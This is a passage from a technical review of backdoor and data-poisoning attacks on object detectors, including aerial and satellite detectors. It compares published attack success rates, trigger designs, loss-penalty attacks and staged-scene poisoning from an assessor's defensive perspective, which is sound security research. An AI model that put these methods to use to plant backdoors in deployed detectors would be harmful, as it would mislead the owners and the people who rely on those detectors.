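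This fits the traffic-sign results after the attacker changed the class names. Faster R-CNN still reported the true class for 86% of the marked signs and FCOS for 34%, compared with 6% for DINO and 3% for YOLOv5. On COCO, however, DINO still reported the true class for 58% of marked objects, more than Faster R-CNN's 45%.

Neither explanation holds for both datasets. The result depends on the data as well as the detector, so an owner shouldn't choose a two-stage detector as protection against hidden objects or assume that a one-stage detector is safe from misclassification.

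### Side effects on the rest of the scene

In a crowded scene, a cue can affect objects that don't carry it. A detector uses more of the image than an object's own box to make its prediction, so a square on one truck's roof may also affect the predictions for neighbouring trucks. *CIS-BA* gives some indication of this in YOLOv3, where the output layer with a 40-by-40 grid responded to a person and an umbrella together. The finer 80-by-80 layer didn't, and *CIS-BA* suggests this is because each of its cells covers too small an area to include both objects.

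Whether the detector also misses objects near the cue probably depends on the training examples. In one version of *TransCAB*, where the boxes in the training image didn't match what it showed, the detector learned to miss other people and bicycles near the shirt. If a cue lies on the ground beside correctly boxed trucks, training raises the detector's confidence in those trucks while the cue is in view, which should teach it to keep detecting nearby objects. If the cue appears only in empty fields, the detector gets no such examples. No experiment here compares the two cases.

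The ASR doesn't count the unmarked objects that the detector misses. Suppose a tester marks 5 of 50 trucks, and the detector misses 4 of the marked trucks and 6 of the others. The ASR is 80%, although the detector has missed 10 trucks in total. *BadDet+* marks one object at a time and checks only whether the detector still finds that one. To measure the side effect, a tester would have to count the unmarked objects that the detector misses in images that contain the cue.

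Some attacks leave other visible errors. When *BadDet+* re-ran the attack by Luo and colleagues, the attack often produced duplicate detections and stray boxes near the marked objects. *BadDet+* suggests that the zero-size boxes probably caused them.

Poisoning can also lower clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that more poison made their attack stronger but lowered mAP on ordinary images. Their own Faster R-CNN lost only half a point at a poisoning rate of 5%, but in the *BadDet+* re-run the mAP fell from 37.0 to 20.4. Deleting the boxes instead of shrinking them left it at 36.6. On DINO, deleting the boxes hid 97% of the marked objects but lowered the mAP from 50.4 to 38.0. An owner with a clean detector for comparison would notice a loss of 12 points. A single site that supplies 0.3% of the tiles is unlikely to cause a loss that large, so a steady mAP is little evidence that no one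 has staged the site.

Correctly boxed objects can also dilute the poison, but only if they carry the cue. Boxed trucks without the mark, for example, do not teach the detector to ignore it. In *CIS-BA*, the attacker removed or renamed only the boxes of people under umbrellas, and the detector learned the exception even though people elsewhere in COCO still had their boxes.

Unmarked objects can still reduce a cue's weight because of how a training program averages the loss. The original RetinaNet divides an image's classification loss by the number of anchors matched to objects. If a cue on bare ground adds 0.2 to the summed loss, it contributes 0.04 in a tile with 5 matched anchors, but only 0.001 in a tile with 200, such as a packed car park. Averaging over a whole batch of images would reduce this difference.

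### Triggers made of relations between objects

In a crowded image, an attacker can also use the spatial relation between two ordinary objects as a trigger, instead of adding a patch or a marking. *CIS-BA* uses a person holding an umbrella overhead and defines this relation by the boxes alone. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie within the width of the umbrella's box.

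A program searches the annotation files for pairs that meet these conditions. In COCO it found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images, or 1.5% of the images. The attacker changes or deletes one person's annotation in each pair, which affects at most about 0.4% of the annotated objects. The misclassification attack relabels the person as "stop sign", and the disappearance attack deletes the person's box. Neither attack changes the images.

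Because the attacker adds no images, the number of poisoned examples depends on how often the relation already occurs. The researchers say the attack needs a poisoning rate above 0.9%, or about 1,060 COCO images. They measured this threshold on one video with YOLOv3, and only for misclassification, so it may differ for disappearance.

The two groups of test videos contain 17,100 frames shot on an iPhone. In the first six videos, a person stays under an umbrella while the light, angle and distance (up to 17 metres) vary. The success rates of about 99% given above come from these videos. In the other three, the person and umbrella move in and out of the defined relation. Misclassification then succeeded in 98.0% of the relevant frames on YOLOv3 and 96.6% on YOLOv8, and disappearance succeeded in 95.4% and 95.9%, respectively.

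The detector sometimes reacted in frames where the relation didn't hold. The average false trigger rate was between 0.5% and 3.9%, but in one video YOLOv8 misclassified the person in 11.0% of these frames. Most errors occurred near the limits of the relation's definition. The results don't include a clean detector's misses in the same videos, so it's unclear how many disappearances would have happened without the poisoning.

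Someone could easily stage a scene with a person under an umbrella, but honest annotators would still box and label that person correctly. The closest honest equivalent to a missing box is a rule like xView's, which leaves out objects that are almost entirely hidden. A dataset owner can count how often relations such as "person under umbrella" occur in the existing annotation files, and check whether boxes go missing or change class in those cases.

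*Phantom* (Huo, Ran et al., 2026) also uses two objects but exploits non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that deletes lower-scoring boxes when several overlap. The attack trains the detector to give the trigger object a higher confidence than the victim. If a car is the trigger and a person the victim, NMS can delete the person's box when the car's box overlaps it enough. That deletion requires NMS to compare boxes of different classes, so it can't happen where NMS runs separately for each class.

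The misclassification version gives the victim a second, false box. In one example, a person is the trigger, a sheep is the victim, and the attacker adds a box labelled "dog" slightly to the sheep's right. The training program makes the detector rank the person above the sheep and the sheep above the dog. When the sheep stands alone, its box deletes the lower-scoring dog box. When a person overlaps the sheep, the person's box can delete the sheep's box. If that happens, the dog box remains and the detector reports a dog.

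Whether *Phantom* changes the annotations depends on the version:

| Intended error | Boxes added to the victim's annotation | Is the training loss changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | None | Yes |
| Misclassification | One, with the false class | Yes |
| Wrong position | One, with the true class in the wrong place | Yes |
| False object | Two | Yes |

The disappearance version therefore leaves the annotations unchanged, but the attacker still has to control the training to add a loss that enforces the order of the confidence scores. An ordinary training program wouldn't include that loss, and someone who only stages overlaps between cars and people can't add it.

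The researchers used at most one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, or 9.1% of the combined set. On four YOLO versions, from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12, the disappearance attack succeeded in 81.5% to 87.7% of cases on COCO and 94.8% to 96.9% on PASCAL VOC. The mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by no more than 0.6 points in any version of the attack. All the COCO success rates in these tests match whole numbers out of 65, which suggests a small test set where one case shifts the rate by 1.5 points. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one YOLO version is more vulnerable than another.

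Huo and colleagues also show examples with real cars and pedestrians outdoors, but they report that the attack is highly sensitive to the trigger's size and position. The attack doesn't currently work on DETR, which has no NMS step to exploit. It should also fail on recent YOLO models without NMS, unless an attacker finds another way to make one object's prediction remove another's.

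## Trigger size, placement and real photographs: re-tests of the success rates

Other attacks, like *Phantom*, depend on the size and position of their triggers. Researchers usually report an ASR for the sizes and positions they used in training. *BadDet+* (Dunnett and colleagues, January 2026) re-ran several published attacks under common conditions, and most of the disappearance attacks were much weaker than the original papers suggest. It also introduced a stronger attack, which requires the attacker to control training.

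### What a success rate counts

The usual ASR for a misclassification attack doesn't measure whether the detector also reports the object's real class. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a true detection rate (TDR), the share of marked objects that the detector still finds under their real class. If a tester marks 100 trucks and the detector reports a bus on 95 of them and a truck on 60, the ASR is 95% and the TDR is 60%, so at least 55 trucks have both labels.

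Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by the fall in mAP, but mAP also falls when the detector adds duplicate or misplaced boxes. The re-run of their attack shows how far mAP and ASR can diverge:

| Detector | mAP with every object marked | Marked objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44% |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 29% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 98% |

On mAP alone, the attack looks almost perfect on all three detectors. FCOS nevertheless still found 71% of the marked objects.

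For each object, Dunnett and colleagues make a separate copy of the test image, put the trigger on that object only, and check whether the detector still reports a box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. Every object then counts equally, and triggers on neighbouring objects can't affect the result.

The COCO results lack a clean-detector control, so they include some objects the detector would have missed anyway. Ordinary misses must be rare on the traffic-sign images in the same study, because one weak attack on them had an ASR of 0.00%.

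The reporting threshold matters too, so an ASR measured at one threshold doesn't carry over to an owner who uses another.

### The clean-label disappearance attack at other sizes

Cheng and colleagues used the same patch size, in pixels, to train and test their disappearance attack. In use, a trigger looks smaller the further it is from the camera. Dunnett and colleagues therefore re-tested the attack with triggers scaled to a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels.

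They trained one version of each detector with background patches of a single size, as in the original attack, and another with patches of random sizes. The annotations stayed correct in both cases.

| COCO results | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of the clean detector | 39.2 | 37.0 | 50.4 |
| **Training patches of one size** | | | |
| ASR, trigger of fixed size | 56.0% | 61.8% | 50.7% |
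| ASR, trigger scaled to the object | 33.4% | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| mAP on ordinary images | 35.3 | 35.7 | 44.1 |
| **Training patches of random sizes** | | | |
| ASR, trigger of fixed size | 53.1% | 61.6% | 78.2% |
| ASR, trigger scaled to the object | 55.2% | 61.9% | 79.9% |
| mAP on ordinary images | 35.5 | 35.1 | 38.5 |

Scaling the trigger lowered the original attack's success rate by 19 to 24 points, apparently because the detectors had learned to respond to the patch at only one size. When the trigger size was randomized during training, the results for fixed and scaled triggers differed by only about two points.

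On DINO, random trigger sizes also raised the ASR for fixed-size triggers from 50.7% to 78.2%. They lowered mAP by 12 points, though, which an owner with a clean detector for comparison would notice. Faster R-CNN with random sizes is more worrying because it missed 62% of the marked objects but lost only 1.9 points of mAP.

These results don't show that Cheng and colleagues measured wrongly. Faster R-CNN, the only detector in both studies, had an ASR with a fixed-size trigger of 61.8% in the re-test and 77.0% in the original, but the setups differed. Dunnett and colleagues used a plain blue square instead of a patch of random noise. Their clean Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 37.0, against 40.3 in the original, so the two groups evidently trained it differently. Cheng and colleagues also tested only large objects that the detector had already found without the patch.

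The re-test of this attack also did not include YOLO models, on which the original attack worked best. The 93.5% figure for YOLOv3 still holds for large objects with a patch of the size used in training. If only a tenth of an owner's objects are that large, the figure applies only to that tenth.

### Moving the trigger

In all their COCO tests, Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger at the centre of the object, as Cheng and colleagues had done. They varied its position only on traffic signs, using the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs. They left the clean-label attack out of these tests because its fixed number of background patches doesn't suit images that vary so much in size.

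The closest available test is of an attack that marks objects and deletes their boxes. YOLOv5 missed 65% of the marked signs when the trigger was in a fixed position on the sign, and 17% when the position was random in both training and testing. Random placement lowered the miss rate from 59% to 28% for FCOS and from 94% to 87% for DINO. Faster R-CNN missed about 4% either way.

Moving the trigger can therefore greatly weaken a disappearance backdoor, though not on every detector. None of these tests covers the clean-label version with the trigger near the edge of a truck instead of in the middle.

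### An attack that adds to the training loss

The new attack in *BadDet+* assumes an attacker who controls the training program, for example a contractor who trains the model for the owner. The attacker marks objects in the training images and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$P = \sum -\log\left[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\right]$$

The sum covers every predicted box whose IoU with a marked object exceeds a set threshold. Here *z* is the raw score that the detector gives the box for the object's real class, *τ* is a chosen boundary, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A box that scores 3 above the boundary adds 3.05 to the loss, a box on the boundary adds 0.69, and a box 3 below it adds 0.05. The slope of the loss at these three scores is 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. Training therefore acts most strongly on boxes that the detector confidently assigns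 to the real class and has little effect on boxes that score well below the boundary.

The penalty acts directly on each box that could still lead to the object's detection, whereas ordinary poison adds a few background examples among thousands. The same penalty works for misclassification, where the attacker also changes the object's label. Once the real class has a low score, the ordinary loss raises the false class's score.

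With a poisoning rate of 50%, the attack hid 97.0% of marked COCO objects from FCOS, 98.5% from Faster R-CNN and 97.6% from DINO. In the misclassification version, the detectors reported the attacker's class for 97% to 99% of the marked objects. The TDR was at most 3.2%, compared with at least 45% in the re-run of Chan and colleagues' attack.

According to an appendix, the penalty should leave predictions on clean images nearly unchanged under simplifying assumptions, such as a final layer that only takes weighted sums. In the experiments, the disappearance version lowered mAP by about 1 point on FCOS and Faster R-CNN but by 6 points on DINO.

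The trigger's colour made little difference overall, though blue often gave the lowest success rate. On FCOS, the blue square hid 84% of traffic signs from the detector, while green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares hid 93% to 96%. If blue is also a weak colour for the clean-label attack, the re-test may have understated that attack's success rate, but Dunnett and colleagues tried the other colours only with their own method.

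They also tried some simple countermeasures. After fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. JPEG compression substantially weakened the backdoor only at settings that also badly reduced mAP.

### Whether poisoned data is enough on its own

An attacker who stages a scene can't add a penalty to the training loss and has to rely on poisoned data. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable for planting strong backdoors in detectors. In an appendix, they argue that disappearance attacks need control of the training to be effective.

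Their results support the weaker claim. Marking traffic signs and deleting their boxes hid 94% of the signs from DINO but only 4% from Faster R-CNN. When they raised the poisoning rate, the disappearance attacks that delete boxes or shrink them to zero either failed to match the penalty attack or badly damaged mAP. Raising the rate made little difference to Morph, which pastes in extra objects.

Some of the paper's figures don't fit the stronger claim. The 94% on DINO came from altered data alone, which lowered mAP by about 3 points. For misclassification on YOLOv5, relabelling the marked signs worked better than the penalty attack, with an ASR of 96.6% against 92.0% and a TDR of 3.1% against 7.5%. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to YOLOv5's classification loss, which already lowers the real class's score sharply once the label is false.

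There is even less evidence on the clean-label attack. The tests with more poison used traffic signs and left this attack out, so the re-test covers it only on COCO and only at the original work's default poisoning rates, which are higher than a single site is likely to supply. But with random patch sizes, correct annotations and ordinary training, 55% to 80% of the marked objects disappeared.

It is therefore reasonable to call the attack "unreliable" when the attacker doesn't know which detector the owner uses, but that gives the owner little assurance about a detector they haven't tested.

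### A real T-shirt in front of the camera

In these experiments, a program drew the triggers into finished images, whereas the T-shirt studies used a real T-shirt as the trigger. In *Dangerous Cloak*, an early version of *Dangerous Cloaking*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to overlook anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. Both papers report the same success rates for the same 17 main videos, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

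Three volunteers wore the blue shirt, and black and yellow versions of it, in videos shot indoors and outdoors. The researchers took 502 images from the videos, about 3% of the training set, and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They later added 50 images taken in poor light or from further away. The missing boxes are false annotations, so the attack isn't clean-label. But the trigger images are unedited photographs of staged scenes, so the experiment is a good test of what a detector could learn if annotators overlooked the wearer.

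In their first tests, the researchers did not change the training program. YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet missed the wearer in an average of at least 90% of frames in every type of scene, including a basketball court with more than ten people at distances of up to 10 metres. None of the wearers in the test videos appeared in the training images.

The success rates are percentages of video frames. Each video lasts 6 to 22 seconds at 60 frames per second, so it contributes hundreds of nearly identical frames. A 100% rate across the 540 frames of a nine-second video is therefore closer to one success than to 540. The roughly 11,400 frames also show only one kind of shirt.

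Tests with the bear hidden or with different shirts give some idea of what triggered the backdoor. When the wearer walked away and the bear was out of sight, the detector missed the person in only 5 of 661 frames. It also detected people in bear shirts of colours that weren't in the training images. With three other designs on blue shirts, it missed the wearer in 0.4%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to a lack of training images with other designs on blue. These tests show that the poisoned detector could still find people in similar scenes, but they don't replace testing a clean detector on the same shirt, which neither paper reports.

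Adding the 50 extra images raised the average share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer from 85.9% to 97.9%. Most of the gain came in indoor and long-distance videos, and in one basketball-court video the rate rose from 58.2% to 100%. A real trigger can evidently fail in conditions missing from the training images, and a few images of those conditions may be enough to correct this.

The same images had very little effect on Faster R-CNN, with an average ASR of 14.3%. Two videos at the entrance to an underground car park, with ASRs of 89.2% and 80.8%, account for most of that average. The other 14 attack videos averaged 4.2%. Ma and colleagues attribute the low ASR to the random sampling of background regions in the detector's first stage.

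They then assumed the attacker controls training. They added a loss that made the network's internal representation of the wearer resemble that of a grey block, and had the first stage treat regions on the wearer as background far more often. The average ASR rose to 94.0%, and the mAP stayed within 0.1 points of the clean detector's.

Cheng and colleagues did implant a disappearance backdoor in Faster R-CNN by changing only the data, but they poisoned every image. The two results suggest that two-stage detectors resist small amounts of poison but not large ones. This is an inference across different triggers and datasets, since neither group varied the amount of poison when attacking Faster R-CNN.

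Ma and colleagues also tested the backdoored CenterNet after training it further to recognise elephants and stop signs, as someone who downloaded it might do. The average ASR fell from 99.0% to 78.5%, with much larger losses in some videos. Cheng and colleagues saw a smaller drop after fine-tuning their YOLOv3 on clean images.

### Drawn triggers and real traffic signs

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that poison the data with drawn triggers and then use a real one. It reports that drawn triggers, though effective on classifiers, don't produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. Their alternative, Morph, adds images of physical triggers to the training data. In clips on their demonstration page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, the detector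 overlooks stop signs and give-way signs that carry the trigger, and in other clips it reports cars as motorcycles. The clips show that such failures can happen outside the laboratory, but not how often.

Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on street images with drawn blue squares as triggers, and for Morph followed its own recipe. They then tested each detector on unseen street images with drawn squares and on photographs of real signs with physical squares, which Doan and colleagues had published. The table gives the ASR for triggers in fixed positions, with drawn triggers before the arrow and real ones after it.

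| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, marked signs renamed | 93% → 80% | 96% → 94% | 94% → 80% | 97% → 82% |
| Misclassification, Morph | 60% → 77% | 71% → 76% | 22% → 42% | 66% → 74% |
| Disappearance, boxes of marked signs deleted | 59% → 15% | 4% → 1% | 94% → 70% | 65% → 36% |
| Disappearance, Morph | 13% → 15% | 13% → 8% | 64% → 55% | 54% → 51% |
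| Disappearance, penalty attack | 94% → 60% | 95% → 62% | 98% → 85% | 93% → 66% |

The disappearance results largely agree with Doan and colleagues. The attack that deletes boxes lost 24 to 45 points of ASR on the three detectors where it had worked, and even the penalty attack lost 13 to 34. But for misclassification, the attack with drawn triggers lost at most 15 points and still beat Morph on real signs for every detector. So the claim that drawn triggers fail in the real world is too broad, at least for the ASR.

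The detectors also reported the real class more often on the photographs. After the penalty attack for misclassification, the TDR of FCOS was 7% with drawn triggers and 44% with real ones. The signs in the photographs may be larger or clearer, which would make them harder to hide and easier to recognise. The two sets of images differ in more than the trigger, so the gap in the table doesn't measure the effect of the trigger alone.

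Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, found that attacks had low success in the real world mainly because the triggers in the training images had a fixed size. They scaled the trigger to each object instead. Changes in light and rain still weakened it, so they also trained the detector on disturbed copies of the trigger. These remedies require the attacker to alter annotations and control the training.

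Triggers digitally added to training images have also worked with real objects in lane detection. The attack in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds two traffic cones in a set arrangement to the training images. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), real cones placed on the road then activated the backdoor.

### When the owner's camera photographs the trigger

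An attacker who stages scenes uses a photographed object as the trigger, both in training and when the detector is in use. The gap between drawn and real triggers may therefore matter less to this attacker than to one who edits image files. This is an inference, since none of the studies above tests a staged scene from start to finish.

The T-shirt experiments are the main support for it, because the detectors learned a real shirt from unedited photographs and responded to it on new people in new places. Morph also trains on images of physical triggers, and its success rate fell little or not at all on real signs, although it was often low to begin with. In classification, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports effective attacks on face recognition using photographs of real trigger objects, with no digital manipulation. None of these experiments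 compares drawn and photographed versions of the same trigger with everything else held equal. The lane-detection result and the misclassification rows in the table also show that the gap can be small to begin with, in which case the attacker gains little from avoiding it.

Angle, light and distance still matter because they can change how the trigger appears in an image. The bear shirt stopped working when the wearer turned away, and YOLOv3 responded to it less often in dim or distant scenes until the researchers added images of such scenes. Liu and colleagues trained on images of a mug from several sides so that the backdoor would work across viewpoints and scales. Size and angle vary less in overhead images than in street images, but shadows still change with the time of day.

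Seasonal change is a further difficulty, and none of these experiments covers it. Snow can bury a marking, dry grass can change its contrast with the ground, and paint fades. If the training images all date from one summer, a cue may look different by the following winter. A cue left in place for a year would appear in more varied images, but the attacker doesn't choose which of them the owner uses.

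It is hard to predict how varying the trigger's size and position in training will affect the poison. Random patch sizes made the clean-label attack work better on scaled triggers, but random positions weakened the attack that deleted the boxes of traffic signs, so an assessor can't assume that natural variation protects the detector.

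## Detectors for aerial and satellite images

Nearly all the experiments so far used everyday photographs or street scenes. The few researchers who have planted backdoors in models for overhead images changed the labels. An assessor has to combine their results with the street-level ones, which mostly involve objects that fill many more pixels.

### Backdoors in scene classification and land-cover mapping

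The first backdoor attacks on satellite-image models targeted scene classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, credit Brewer and colleagues with the first such attack, which put a white square of 25 by 25 pixels on the images. That square would be 7.5 metres wide in the UC Merced collection, where each pixel spans 0.3 metres of ground.

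Dräger and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would not notice. Their program uses a wavelet transform to split an image into a coarse version, with the broad changes in brightness and colour, and the fine detail. It mixes 60% of the image's coarse version with 40% of the trigger's, then puts the original detail back. For example, a coarse brightness of 100 in the image and 150 in the trigger becomes 120. The edges of roads and buildings stay sharp because most of the information about them is in the detail. The trigger was either a blend of ten images from different classes ("Mixup") or slices of ten images placed side by side ("Mixcut").

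The researchers poisoned 30% of the training images and moved each image's label to the next class in the list. They also attacked segmentation models, which give every pixel a class such as "road" or "building", by shifting the pixel labels in the same way. The table shows one network for each task.

| | Scene classification (ResNet18, UC Merced): accuracy on clean images | ASR | Segmentation (PSPNet, Vaihingen): mean F1 score on clean images | ASR |
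|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 95.7% | – | 83.1 | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 82.2 | 15.5% |
| Wavelet, Mixup trigger | 92.2% | 73.3% | 82.3 | 85.3% |
| Wavelet, Mixcut trigger | 93.8% | 88.8% | 77.9 | 86.2% |

Any wrong class counted as a success, so these rates include ordinary mistakes. The unpoisoned ResNet18 mislabelled about 4% of clean images. For segmentation, much of the white square's 15.5% may be ordinary error, but the results include no figure for an unpoisoned model on the same marked images to compare it with. But on AID, a larger collection of Google Earth images, the visible square was nearly as effective against ResNet18 as the Mixcut trigger, succeeding in 93.6% of cases compared with 97.6%.

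These results show that models trained on overhead images can learn backdoors, including ones that are hard for an inspector to see. They provide little evidence about staging, because the attacker edited both the image files and the labels, and the wavelet trigger changes the brightness of the entire image, which nobody can do from the ground. Segmentation also lacks the unlabeled background that makes detectors attractive to a clean-label attacker, because annotators label the ground as well as the objects on it.

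### Shifted boxes: the Object Offset Backdoor Attack

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present *OOBA* (Object Offset Backdoor Attack), which they call the first backdoor method made specifically for object detection in remote sensing (images taken from aircraft, drones and satellites). They argue that existing methods fail to capture the characteristics of overhead images and are limited because they change the training data in only one way.

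Their attack changes the annotations in two ways. "Position Offset" moves the box off its object, so that the detector learns to report the object in the wrong place when the trigger is present. "Class Modification" gives the object the wrong class. Overhead images have plenty of empty ground where a shifted box can go. Huang and colleagues say that the extra background inside the box helps the detector learn the backdoor on tiny objects. A guess at the reason is that a vehicle a dozen pixels wide gives the detector little to learn from, so even a narrow strip of ground adds a lot.

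Even a small shift in a detector's box can count as an error. A truck 12 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 40 by 12 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel. If the detector places its box five pixels too far to one side, or 1.5 metres on the ground, the IoU with the correct box is 0.41. A test that requires an IoU of 0.5 would then count one missed truck and one false detection. The error would not change the total number of trucks detected, but it would matter to someone who needs exact positions.

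Huang and colleagues tested the attack on NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, two public collections of overhead images. In their abstract, they claim state-of-the-art attack performance but name no detectors and give no success rates, so an assessor can't quantify the risk from the abstract.

The nearest figures come from *ShrinkBox* (2025), which attacks the size of the box instead of its position. With 4% of the street-scene dataset KITTI poisoned, the attack succeeded in 96% of cases on the detector YOLOv9m, where success meant that the reported box was close enough to the attacker's intended shrunken box. The detector's mAP did not suffer, but the average error of a program that estimates distance from the boxes rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres on poisoned samples. In overhead images, the size of a box directly gives the object's length, so an owner who tells trucks from cars by length could face a similar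 problem, though no experiment has tested this.

An attacker who can only stage scenes can't carry out either attack, because both need false boxes in the training data. These attacks matter more to an owner who buys annotations or downloads a dataset. A small share of shifted boxes might pass a quality check like xView's, which tolerates some boxes that don't match the experts'.

### Poisoned detectors trained on DOTA

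Huang and colleagues' claim to be first needs a qualification, because in 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *object-detection-feb2023*, a set of detectors for testing tools that look for backdoors in finished models. The set belonged to TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme in detail. The public part of the set contains 128 models, half of them poisoned according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the official record of the data. Another 384 models were for testing the tools.

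NIST trained some of the detectors on aerial images from DOTA-v2.0 and others on street scenes with invented traffic signs. It used Faster R-CNN and SSD, a one-stage detector, for both kinds of image. It also trained DETR models, but not on DOTA, because their training was unstable.

The triggers in this set have four kinds of effect. They change an object's class, remove its box, add a box around the trigger, or move the object's box up, down, left or right by the box's own size, so that it no longer overlaps its old position. NIST therefore had a box-moving trigger three years before Huang and colleagues' paper. The set included aerial detectors, but NIST doesn't state in its description which effects occur in the DOTA models. Huang and colleagues may still have been the first to design a method around the properties of overhead images.

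Some of NIST's triggers work only under certain conditions, such as a particular colour, shape, texture or position on the object. These features are harder to distinguish on small objects, because a square and a triangle, for example, look much alike when they are four pixels wide.

NIST built these models to have backdoors, so they show that a party who controls the data and the training can plant one in an aerial detector. They don't show how little poisoned data the attack needs, or whether it would work with correct annotations.

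### Temperature as a trigger

Thermal infrared cameras record heat, and detectors that use them work at night. In *Physical Backdoor* (2024), the trigger is a patch that is warmer or cooler than its surroundings, so it appears as a distinct shade of grey. One version of the attack affects the object that carries the patch, and the other affects objects within a set distance of it, even if they carry no patch themselves.

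The attack changes class names or deletes boxes in the training data, so it is not clean-label. The highest success rates were 98.21% with drawn triggers and 98.38% in physical tests with an infrared camera. The cameras were on vehicles and at the roadside, and none looked down from above.

Chan and colleagues' method, designed for ordinary photographs, caused the intended misclassification in only 29.7% of cases on infrared images, compared with 97.1% for the infrared attack. An assessor of detectors for overhead images therefore can't assume that a success rate carries over from one type of sensor to another.

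The other result is that smaller triggers reduced accuracy on ordinary images more. When the patch was a fifth as wide as the object, accuracy fell by 5.6 points for people and 3.4 points for cars. When it was a tenth as wide, the attack still succeeded 98.1% of the time, but accuracy fell by 36.0 points for people and 19.6 points for cars, which an owner would probably notice. The detector probably had trouble telling marked objects from unmarked ones, so the false annotations on the marked objects also affected the rest. If the same happens in overhead images, a trigger that is tiny compared with its object would be hard to plant without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but nobody appears to have tested this.

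### No clean-label or staged attack found

A search of research papers up to October 2026 found no clean-label poisoning attack on an aerial or satellite detector, and no attack in which someone staged a real scene to poison such a detector. The search was limited and excluded news reports, so such attacks may exist. Poisoning research on military detectors, such as *AutoDetect* (2025), has focused on patch-based methods.

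Existing physical attacks on aerial detectors happen when the detector is in use, not during training. *ColorFD* (2026) aims to hide aircraft from a detector that the attacker can query but not inspect. It reports an evaluation on 100 DIOR images containing 407 aircraft. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) alters the background instead of the object and tries to make the change hard for people to see.

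These are evasion attacks, so screening the training data doesn't protect against them. They also complicate any test for a backdoor, because a pattern on an aircraft may fool a clean detector too. An attacker who can paint a surface and wants to hide one aircraft may find evasion easier than poisoning, since it doesn't depend on the detector's owner collecting and annotating the right images months earlier.

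The rest of this section is therefore inference from the street-level experiments, based on which of the experiments' conditions an overhead image can meet.

### Tiles

Aerial and satellite images are often too large for a detector to process whole, so owners cut them into overlapping tiles. A tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the size Ding and colleagues used, covers a square about 307 metres wide at 0.3 metres per pixel. The truck in the earlier example fills about 0.04% of that tile. Even with ten such trucks, more than 99% of the tile would be background, so an attacker who stages scenes has a large area where an honest annotator will draw no box.

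If 1,024-pixel-wide tiles overlap by 200 pixels, a new tile begins every 824 pixels, and a 40-pixel-long truck parked along the row has about a 10% chance of being cut by the left or right edge of some tile. The overlap ensures that the whole truck also appears in another tile. But if the tiling program drops the box around the cut piece because too little of the truck is visible, the detector learns to treat that piece as background.

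The annotator's box was correct in the full image and disappeared later. These errors affect marked and unmarked trucks alike, so they shouldn't teach the detector anything about a particular cue. They are still a reason to inspect the tiles with their boxes drawn, as well as the annotated originals. A program that masks small pieces or excludes them from the loss avoids the problem.

Tiles also overlap when the detector is in use, and with these tile sizes about 43% of the ground appears in at least two. To hide a truck there, an attacker needs the detector to miss it in every tile that shows it, whereas a false truck needs to appear in only one. The overlap probably helps the owner only slightly, because the tiles show the truck with the same pixels and the detector will tend to make the same mistake in each.

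Cutting an image into tiles doesn't change the size in pixels of the objects in it, but some owners then shrink the tiles. Reducing a 1,024-pixel tile to 640 pixels raises the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, from 0.3 to 0.48 metres. A vehicle 3.5 metres wide shrinks from about 12 pixels to 7. An assessor should use the ground sample distance of the image that enters the detector, which may be coarser than the figure in the supplier's brochure.

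### Rotated boxes

Vehicles and ships in overhead images can point in any direction, and an upright box fits them badly when they lie at an angle. The example truck, parked at 45 degrees, needs an upright box about 37 pixels square but fills only 35% of it, and the rest is ground. Many aerial detectors therefore use rotated boxes, which turn with the object.

The choice between upright and rotated boxes decides which ground counts as background. If a cue lies on the ground near the corner of a diagonal truck, an upright box may include it in the region labelled "truck". A rotated box leaves the same cue outside, where it counts as background. Two detectors trained on the same images, with equally careful annotation, could therefore learn opposite associations for the cue.

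Nobody seems to have measured how much the use of rotated boxes matters for poisoning. *FFA* (2024) reports attacks on seven rotated-box detectors with images from DOTA and UCAS-AOD, another aerial collection, but these attacks edit the image after the detector has been trained. NIST used Faster R-CNN and SSD models from a standard software library, whose versions return upright boxes.

### How many pixels a trigger gets

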